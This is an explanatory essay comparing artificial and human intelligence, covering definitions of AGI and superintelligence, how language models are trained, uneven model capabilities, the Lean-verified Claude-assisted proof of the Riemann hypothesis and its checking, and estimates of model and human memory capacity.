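# Artificial and human intelligence compared: mathematics, memory, the senses and communication, and why far more capable AI would be hard to predict

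## What is being compared: general intelligence, language models and human baselines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines for tasks that take intelligence when people do them. For most of the field's history, each machine did one task, so comparing it with people was fairly easy. A chess program, for example, could play against the world champion. The systems of the 2020s are harder to compare with people because the same program writes essays, solves equations, describes photographs and repairs software, some of it better than almost any person and some of it surprisingly badly.

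This led to a dispute in late November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the result amazing but denied that it meant general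 intelligence, because a generally intelligent machine would not have needed a mathematician to guide it (Marcus, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, 2026).

A good part of the disagreement was about what words mean, but it was also partly about facts nobody has yet. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* set out two possibilities: that the proof puts AI close to superintelligence, or that the ability behind it does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

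### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people, including groups of experts, in nearly all of those tasks. Most researchers would accept both definitions, but neither specifies which people or which tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

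Definitions of AGI now differ even within one company. Google (2025) defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" when it announced Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety. The paper used a much higher standard, "Exceptional AGI", which Tom's Hardware Italia's *l'AGI è sicura secondo DeepMind* describes as a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured in ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception.

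A hypothetical system might outperform 95 in 100 adults at eight of ten abilities, but only 30 in 100 at the other two, say learning from experience and dealing with people. If tasks divide evenly among the abilities, the system meets Google's short definition, since eight in ten is "most". It fails *A Definition of AGI*, because a well-educated adult has no such gaps. It also fails as Exceptional AGI, because even its eight strong abilities fall short of the required 99 in 100. A claim that AGI has or has not arrived is therefore close to empty until the speaker names a definition. But each of these three definitions is testable to some degree, so Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, cited by Tom's Hardware Italia, seems to go too far in calling the whole concept too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation.

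*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of guidance, so a system that needed Alpöge's guidance could still be AGI in this sense. Marcus's objection in the November dispute is stronger under Gubrud's definition, which requires the machine to take over wherever human intelligence was necessary. LeCun's objection is relevant to the median definition if driving counts as a cognitive task, because the median adult can drive.

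Musk's claim fares worst. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually all domains, which rules out programs that are superhuman in only one. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify the date because people can do more with better tools, so the human baseline rises as technology improves. At the extreme, people could match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the task.

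There is also a way to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent π by its average success over all tasks that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over the tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use it only as background for describing intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions that need not have sharp boundaries.

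### How a language model works

Claude is a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, and often images and sound, and then trained further to answer, reason and act. The network is a very long calculation whose result depends on the input and on the model's parameters, or weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned.

Text enters the network as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of existing text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the text begins "The capital of France is" and the network gives the true continuation, "Paris", a probability of 0.1. The error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the probability had been 0.5, the error would have been about 0.7. The training program shifts each parameter slightly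 in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next stretch. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, many facts and some patterns of argument, because all of these help predict what comes next.

According to the Russian report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a second stage of training refines the model for reasoning and following instructions. Part of this stage is training by reward. The model produces answers, a person, another model or a checking program scores them, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often score an answer by comparing it with the known result or by running the code. Models trained this way usually write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

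The model's parameters normally stay fixed while someone is using it. The model calculates one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It can use only what fits in its context window, a limit counted in tokens that covers the request, any documents supplied and the model's output so far.

A surrounding program, often called a harness, can connect the model to tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. If the model's output includes a request to run code, the harness runs the code and adds the result to the context window. An agent is a model set up to work on a task over many such rounds. For example, an agent might work on a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The agent might write a few lines, receive an error message, rewrite the lines and try again, for as long as the computing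 budget lasts.

It is therefore unclear whether to compare people with a language model alone or with the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system because its parts are hard to separate and people use them together. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

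### Which people, and which measure

"Better than humans" can mean better than typical adults, experts, the best individual or a group. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and measuring the percentage of them it outperforms. This is a sensible baseline for AGI, but it is easy to misread. In most countries fewer than one adult in a hundred is a lawyer, so a system at the 99th percentile in legal reasoning could still be worse at it than every lawyer.

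They also want both sides to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. It is easy to take a browser away from both, but harder to take reference books away from a language model, because its parameters already hold much of their content.

A comparison also requires choosing what to measure. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct. Cost, reliability and peak performance can each give a different ranking. An example with invented numbers shows how much the rankings can differ.

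Suppose an accountant and an AI system face the same 100 questions. The accountant always answers the same 80 correctly. She needs half an hour per question and charges 40 dollars an hour. The system takes a minute and costs ten cents per attempt. It is always right on 60 of the questions and has a 30 percent chance of being right on each attempt at the other 40.

With one attempt per question, the system gets 60 + 40 × 0.3 = 72 right, and the accountant wins. If the system gets ten attempts at each question and only its best counts, the chance that all ten fail on a hard question is 0.7 to the tenth power, just under 3 per cent. It then answers about 99 of the 100 questions correctly and wins clearly. If all ten attempts must be correct, it scores 60.

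Ten attempts by the system cost one dollar, compared with 20 dollars for the accountant, but somebody has to pick out the correct answer. If the accountant does this at five minutes per attempt, the checking alone costs 33 dollars, so the system becomes more expensive than the accountant. This assumes she can recognise correct answers that she could not have found herself. If a program can do the checking, the price stays near one dollar.

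Which of these figures matters depends on the use. Coey observes in *On Jaggedness* that best-case performance matters where one success is enough, as with a proof or a new drug, and worst-case performance matters where one failure can be catastrophic. Writing proofs in Lean is about as favourable to a machine as a task can be, because one success is enough and a program can check it. Driving is close to the least favourable, because one failure can be catastrophic.

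### The uneven profile

Real systems, like the imaginary one in the accountant's example, have strengths and weaknesses, often where nobody would think to look. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. This uneven profile is usually called "jagged". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats the attribution of the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

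People also have uneven abilities, but the gaps in language models' abilities are unusually hard to predict. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one, and a small change in phrasing can change whether the answer is correct. The same paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants used AI on realistic tasks. Their work improved substantially on some tasks and got worse on others that appeared similar. A high average score is therefore little help to a user who cannot tell which kind of task they have.

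It is not yet known why the profile is uneven. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that the training data is the cause, because texts and images record what people did but only faintly record the mental processes behind it. A model would therefore learn an ability well if it leaves clear traces in behaviour, and poorly if it doesn't. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* describes a deliberately small experiment in which a network learned to predict the next board of records in a sequence. The task had two known layers. The first computed five sums from each board. The second combined the category of one of those sums with a mode carried over from earlier boards to set the odds for the next board's category. The network also learned the first layer's sums, but only patchily, and the gaps accounted for some of its wrong predictions. So,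 at least in a toy case, a system can become good at a task without fully learning the underlying steps. Whether the same happens in a model of Claude's size is much harder to establish, because nobody has a list of the steps it should be computing.

If a system counts as AGI only when its weakest abilities reach the human median, its strongest will by then be far above the median, so a machine that is simply equal to a person may never exist. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

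### Human tests and machine minds

Psychologists measure an ability with a short test that stands in for it. For example, they ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards because those who do it well also tend to do well at other tasks that require holding things in mind. A language model has the whole list in its context window, so a perfect score on the same test is poor evidence of how well it would do at those other tasks.

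Burnell and colleagues list construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it stands for, among the main uncertainties in comparing machines with people. The test questions may have been in the training text, in which case a correct answer shows recall. The format of a task can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability. Chance also affects scores, since the same model can give very different answers to the same question. Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions, several formats for each ability, and an explicit statement of the uncertainty. *A Definition of AGI* adapts test batteries designed for people, so it is especially exposed to the digit-list problem, which private questions would not solve.

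In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls AI an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and recommends studying it with the methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. One of her cautionary cases is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the correct number. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst had to change the test conditions to discover this, because more sums of the same kind would not have revealed it.

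Burnell and colleagues assess only what a system can accomplish, deliberately leaving aside the mechanisms behind it. This is reasonable for a fixed job if the test resembles the job, though they add that no cognitive test replaces a trial in the actual workflow. Mechanisms matter when someone uses the tasks a system has passed to predict how it will do on untried ones, and any claim of general intelligence involves such a prediction.

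## Mathematics: the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude did it in about six weeks. Computers have confirmed that the proof is correct. The comparison between AI and people also depends on how much of the work was Claude's, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

### What the hypothesis states

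The hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Primes are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral gives a good estimate of how many there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error always stays small. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that it is then below √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a trillion, that bound is about 1.1 million.

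Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum converges to a value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that all of these have real part 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate of the primes, and the wave grows faster if the real part is larger. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually push the error past Schoenfeld's limit.

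*The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had good reason not to accept this as proof. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x at which anyone has counted them, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes underestimate it. The first place where mathematicians know this happens is near 10^316.

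### Six weeks with Claude

Claude had already tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis. That attempt produced a proof, which Anthropic published in August 2026, that more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros are simple (each counts only once) and have real part 1/2. Brian Conrey had reached two fifths in 1989, and later work had barely improved on that.

Alpöge began serious work on 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He started by adapting existing methods, then turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several techniques. A day later they had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a larger family of functions. He announced the result in a four-page note on his website, with links to the Lean files.

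Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the starting point was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. He proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where it comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. His method uses a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with repetition, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. To confirm the repetition, Stepanov checked that the polynomial's derivatives were zero there too. Nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method does not carry over directly.

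Alpöge wrote that he found a substitute for differentiation in a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He credited Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the length grows with the square root of the primes involved, so a prime near a million would need on the order of a thousand lifts. MeteoWeb credits Claude with the chain itself, which is more than Alpöge's own account supports. But he did write that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

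The Lean check can't show how much Claude contributed, because the certificate would be identical if Claude had only typed out Alpöge's ideas. The main evidence for Claude's share is Alpöge's word, and he works for the company that sells Claude. That company went public in the same week (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. He also used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders cannot try to repeat the work.

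Still, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts he credited to Claude, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Publishing that is embarrassing for a number theorist, which makes it more believable, although it also flatters his employer's product. Anthropic compiled an account of the August session from the complete logs. An account of October and November compiled the same way would be much better evidence than the note.

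### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives its proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* starts with the theorem that 2 = 2, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. "Sorry" marks a gap, which Lean accepts with a warning so that the user can fill it later. As recently as November 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50* gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement whose Lean proof was just "sorry".

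A slightly longer case is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even. By the definition of "even", there are whole numbers m and n such that a = 2m and b = 2n, so the sum is 2m + 2n. The distributive law, which is already in Lean's library, turns this into 2(m + n), which fits the definition of an even number. For each step, Lean needs a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem whose conditions match exactly. It would reject "clearly, the sum is even", which a human reader would accept.

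A small program called the kernel does the final check. Mathematicians can use any method to find the steps, including a language model that is often wrong, because the kernel examines only the finished proof. The kernel could have bugs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

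Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Its kernel would accept a valid proof of 2 = 2 under the name "Riemann hypothesis".

### The four criteria

The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore judged the proof by four criteria that the Xena Project, mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, had published on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

The first is that the formal statement is correct. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a statement without a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but Lean requires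 every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value happened to be zero, the statement would be false without the exception for s = 1, for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted such details.

Alpöge's files also had to compile without errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 of them (17,374,215 lines) and published a record of his checks, which HeadTopics summarises. Dozens of other people also compiled the files and got the same exported proof.

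The theorem in the files then had to match Mathlib's statement. A symbol could have been redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines, by accident or on purpose, so that a familiar name referred to something easier to prove. Volunteers wrote a separate short file containing only Mathlib's statement and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem that Alpöge's files proved. Both tools found an exact match.

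The last criterion is that the proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers. In Sutherland's tests, a checker called nanoda took just under 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on the number of steps, but accepted them once he raised the limit. He also found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so it contains no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and no hidden assumption that the hypothesis is true.

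Two precautions dealt with less likely problems. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

All this took one day, although Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. The joint statement certifies the original hypothesis. Sutherland's record covers five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function but track the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover similar conjectures about wider families of functions. The proof could still be wrong, but only if several programs by different people share a flaw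 that makes them accept it. Few long proofs by people have been checked this strictly.

### The cut to 76,000 lines

Alpöge did not release a readable version. He wrote in his note that a draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated the figure as fact. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that the figure was a joke, but conceded that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

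Volunteers were the first to try to shorten the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes their project, rh-trim, which found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. When the volunteers deleted everything the final theorems did not use, they saved only about 8 per cent, and their shorter version never compiled.

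A version of about 76,000 lines, separate from the volunteers' project, appeared on 25 November. The headline of HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* credits Claude, while Techno-Science credits Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help. According to ITHome, which cites the project's own documentation, Sernau led the work, he and his colleagues gave directions and suggestions, and Claude wrote all of the code and explanations.

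The line counts differ because some include comments and blank lines. With those included, the compact version has about 113,000 lines. By either count, it is less than a hundredth of the original length. A version for human readers has about 300,000 lines of code, or 477,000 lines including comments and blank lines.

According to Sernau's rough description, he replaced the defined terms with their full definitions, which produced one very long, flat proof. This let him find simplifications that the boundaries between the original files had hidden. He then packed the result into new definitions. Some parts also needed entirely new arguments. The new version passed the same kinds of check as the old one, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, compared with 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine for the original. ITHome estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages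 of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate relies on the 250,000-page figure, which Alpöge says was a joke.

### What mathematicians understand so far

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has broken the core argument into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so if an argument shows that such a number is smaller than 1,000 in size, the number must be zero. Stepanov's method is similar, but uses repeated zeros instead of divisibility and degree instead of size. In the proof, the conflict leads to the estimates that produce the exponent 1/2.

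Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December about the last stage of the argument, which MeteoWeb describes. She takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The sample at j⁴ has weight 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the samples together stand in for all the numbers in between. If the sum's growth stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis follows, because a zero off the line would cause upward swings too large for that limit. Holtz proves this implication, but she relies on the Lean proof for the hard part, which is showing that the sum stays below the limit.

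Specialists can therefore follow the outline and the final step, but they still rely on the machine check for the middle. One project has released a fuller exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155. AI did much of the writing, and no independent reviewer has gone through either in full. Rubinstein's own exposition had reached 265 pages by 22 November, with several intermediate results still to prove. IBTimes Australia reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the proof but noted that nobody yet fully understands it.

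The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, but has since moved it to a category called "Active problems", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The article's headline says the institute has accepted the solution, but the text does not support this. The article also attributes the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said its rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. The rules normally require publication in a recognised journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a paper had appeared on the day Holtz published her note, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

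### From set problems to open ones

The proof followed more than a year of rapid progress. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the only problem that no AI system had solved before.

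The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The revision left 43 problems in Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But errors explain little of the rise, since even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable as written, a perfect system could still have scored 58 per cent.

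FrontierMath problems have known answers, but the next results were on open questions. Another of the Clay problems asks whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted proofs that flows governed by several related equations do break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem itself. Clay's official description allows such a force, so the result could qualify. Both results built on the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing forced breakdowns of this kind for several years.

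The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called OpenAI's announcement a milestone but wrote only that the problem "may" have been resolved. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) reports that researchers have since examined how well the formal statements match the claims in ordinary language. That match is the first of the four criteria, and it is harder to achieve for a theorem about fluids than for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one line to state in Mathlib.

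On 6 October, the day Alpöge began serious work on the hypothesis, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Two months later there is still no single verdict on the collection. Outsiders have reproduced some of the Lean proofs, compared some of the formal statements with the manuscripts, and written new formal proofs of several results. Two of these new proofs, one by Alex Kontorovich, confirm that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 11/12. This was a major advance because before October nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, although a proof of the full hypothesis superseded it within six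 weeks. The manuscripts that have passed such checks deserve confidence, while the others are best read as claims.

### Where the advantage comes from

The Riemann proof combines Stepanov's method with elliptic curves, theta functions and automorphic forms. Few number theorists know all four areas well, and Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of automorphic forms. A language model trained on most of the published literature is at least competent in all four, so it can try combinations that would otherwise depend on a chance conversation between several specialists.

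Claude can also try a great many approaches. According to Anthropic, the August session was a single 54-hour conversation between one person and a coordinating copy of Claude. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It launched other copies, each with a written brief that named a target and the earlier reports to read first. Each copy also had to test its argument on a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the hypothesis is false. If the argument worked just as well for that function, it had to contain a mistake. A professor with dozens of students could organise such a search, but probably not in 54 hours.

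Breadth and speed would not be enough without automatic checking. If a model made a mistake in one line in a million, a proof of 17.4 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 35 million. Lean catches such mistakes, so the model can correct them. Automatic checking also lets a model do an enormous amount of routine work. In 2024 Buzzard began a project, with a grant for several years, to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed it in eleven days, in about 14 million lines.

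People still did some essential things. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work towards a promising approach. Sernau saw that the proof could be much shorter and had an idea of how to shorten it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Sometimes people have little to do. In the August session, Claude found the result while attempting something else and volunteered to write it up, though it recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. So far, it is mostly people who explain the proof, with a lot of help from AI. Holtz wrote her note with ChatGPT, and Rubinstein used three AI systems for his exposition.

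### Solving problems and building theory

Many mathematicians object that proving a statement is only part of their work, and perhaps the less important part. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, criticised the November proof on similar grounds. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and he compared it to strip-mining a landscape. Eugenia Cheng denied that the result was mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. This seems unfair, because the Lean files contain every step of the proof,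 while a helicopter leaves no route for climbers to follow.

Tao's objection is stronger, and the history of Stepanov's method supports it. André Weil had proved a more general version of Stepanov's result in the 1940s, but he had to build new foundations for algebraic geometry to do it. The conjectures that grew out of this work led Alexander Grothendieck to rebuild the whole field. Stepanov's proof was far more elementary, and much less followed from it. For decades many number theorists hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come from a grand theory like Weil's and Grothendieck's. If it really comes from extending Stepanov's trick, mathematicians may have the proof without gaining such a theory.

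But mathematicians have already begun to build on the AI results. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites two papers that followed the August result within about two months. One gives a new proof of it, and the other raises the share of zeros from two thirds to 67.35 per cent. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the November method to another family of zeta functions. That proof uses three assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms, which still need to be compared with the published theorems they are meant to express, so Root.cz rightly treats it as unconfirmed. Tao said "almost nothing" when the proof was very new, and Rubinstein's 15 steps and Holtz's criterion have already made that judgement less accurate.

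All of these results nevertheless answer questions that people had asked, in terms that people had invented. A model's definition or conjecture that mathematicians then adopted for their own work would be better evidence of theory building. None of the results from August to November is clearly an example of this. The way models learn may be part of the reason, since a program can score a proof within minutes, but mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new definition is good.

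## Memory: how much a language model stores, holds in view and fails to keep

Claude could combine four areas of number theory in the Riemann proof because its parameters already held something about each of them. Researchers have measured how much parameters can hold, at least for small models. But storage is only one part of memory. People also keep a few things in mind while they work, and a month later they still know much of what they learned. Language models are very different from people in these respects too.

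### Storing random strings

If a model outputs the correct value of 2 to the hundredth power, its parameters may contain the answer or a way to work it out. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell which. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings, which cannot be worked out.

Each string consisted of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a set of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to specify one of 2,048 possibilities, so a whole string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives the correct token a probability p reduces the cost of specifying it to −log₂ p bits. Before training, p is about 1/2,048 and the cost is the full 11 bits. If training raises p to 1/2 for every token, the string costs only 64 bits, and the other 640 must be in the parameters. For N strings, the total is:

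stored bits = 704 · N − L

Here L is the number of bits needed to encode all the strings using the model. Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings. The stored total rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity.

Models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters usually stored at most 3.5 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter, though each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling that memory to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might have fitted more in.

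Morris and colleagues then used real text, where a model can predict a passage well either by storing it or by learning patterns that similar passages share. The models stored details of individual passages until they were full, and only then started to improve on text they had never seen. This may be because a full model can reduce its errors further only by generalising, that is, by using the same parameters for what many passages have in common.

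Large models are well past this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for one bit per 520 tokens of training text, so it can store at most a tiny part of that text word for word.

### Two bits a second

In the best-known study of human memory capacity, *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Landauer (1986) estimated that a normal adult has retained around a billion bits of information from experience. He based this on what people could show they remembered, not on a count of brain cells.

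*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how much an intelligent person could guess. Landauer counted only the difference between the two groups' scores. He converted it to bits and divided by the time spent on learning, which gave close to two bits per second, whatever the material.

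Suppose people have to say which of two pictures they saw earlier. Guessing gives 50 per cent correct answers, which counts as zero bits of memory. A perfect score counts as one bit per pair, and 90 per cent correct counts as about 0.53 bits. The test cannot measure more than one bit per pair, however vividly people remember the picture.

At two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would accumulate nearly 3 billion bits in 70 years. Landauer also used measured rates of loss from long-term memory, and his estimates were around a billion bits. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

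### 450 gigabytes against 125 megabytes

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. That is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, for human memory, though the ratio doesn't mean much.

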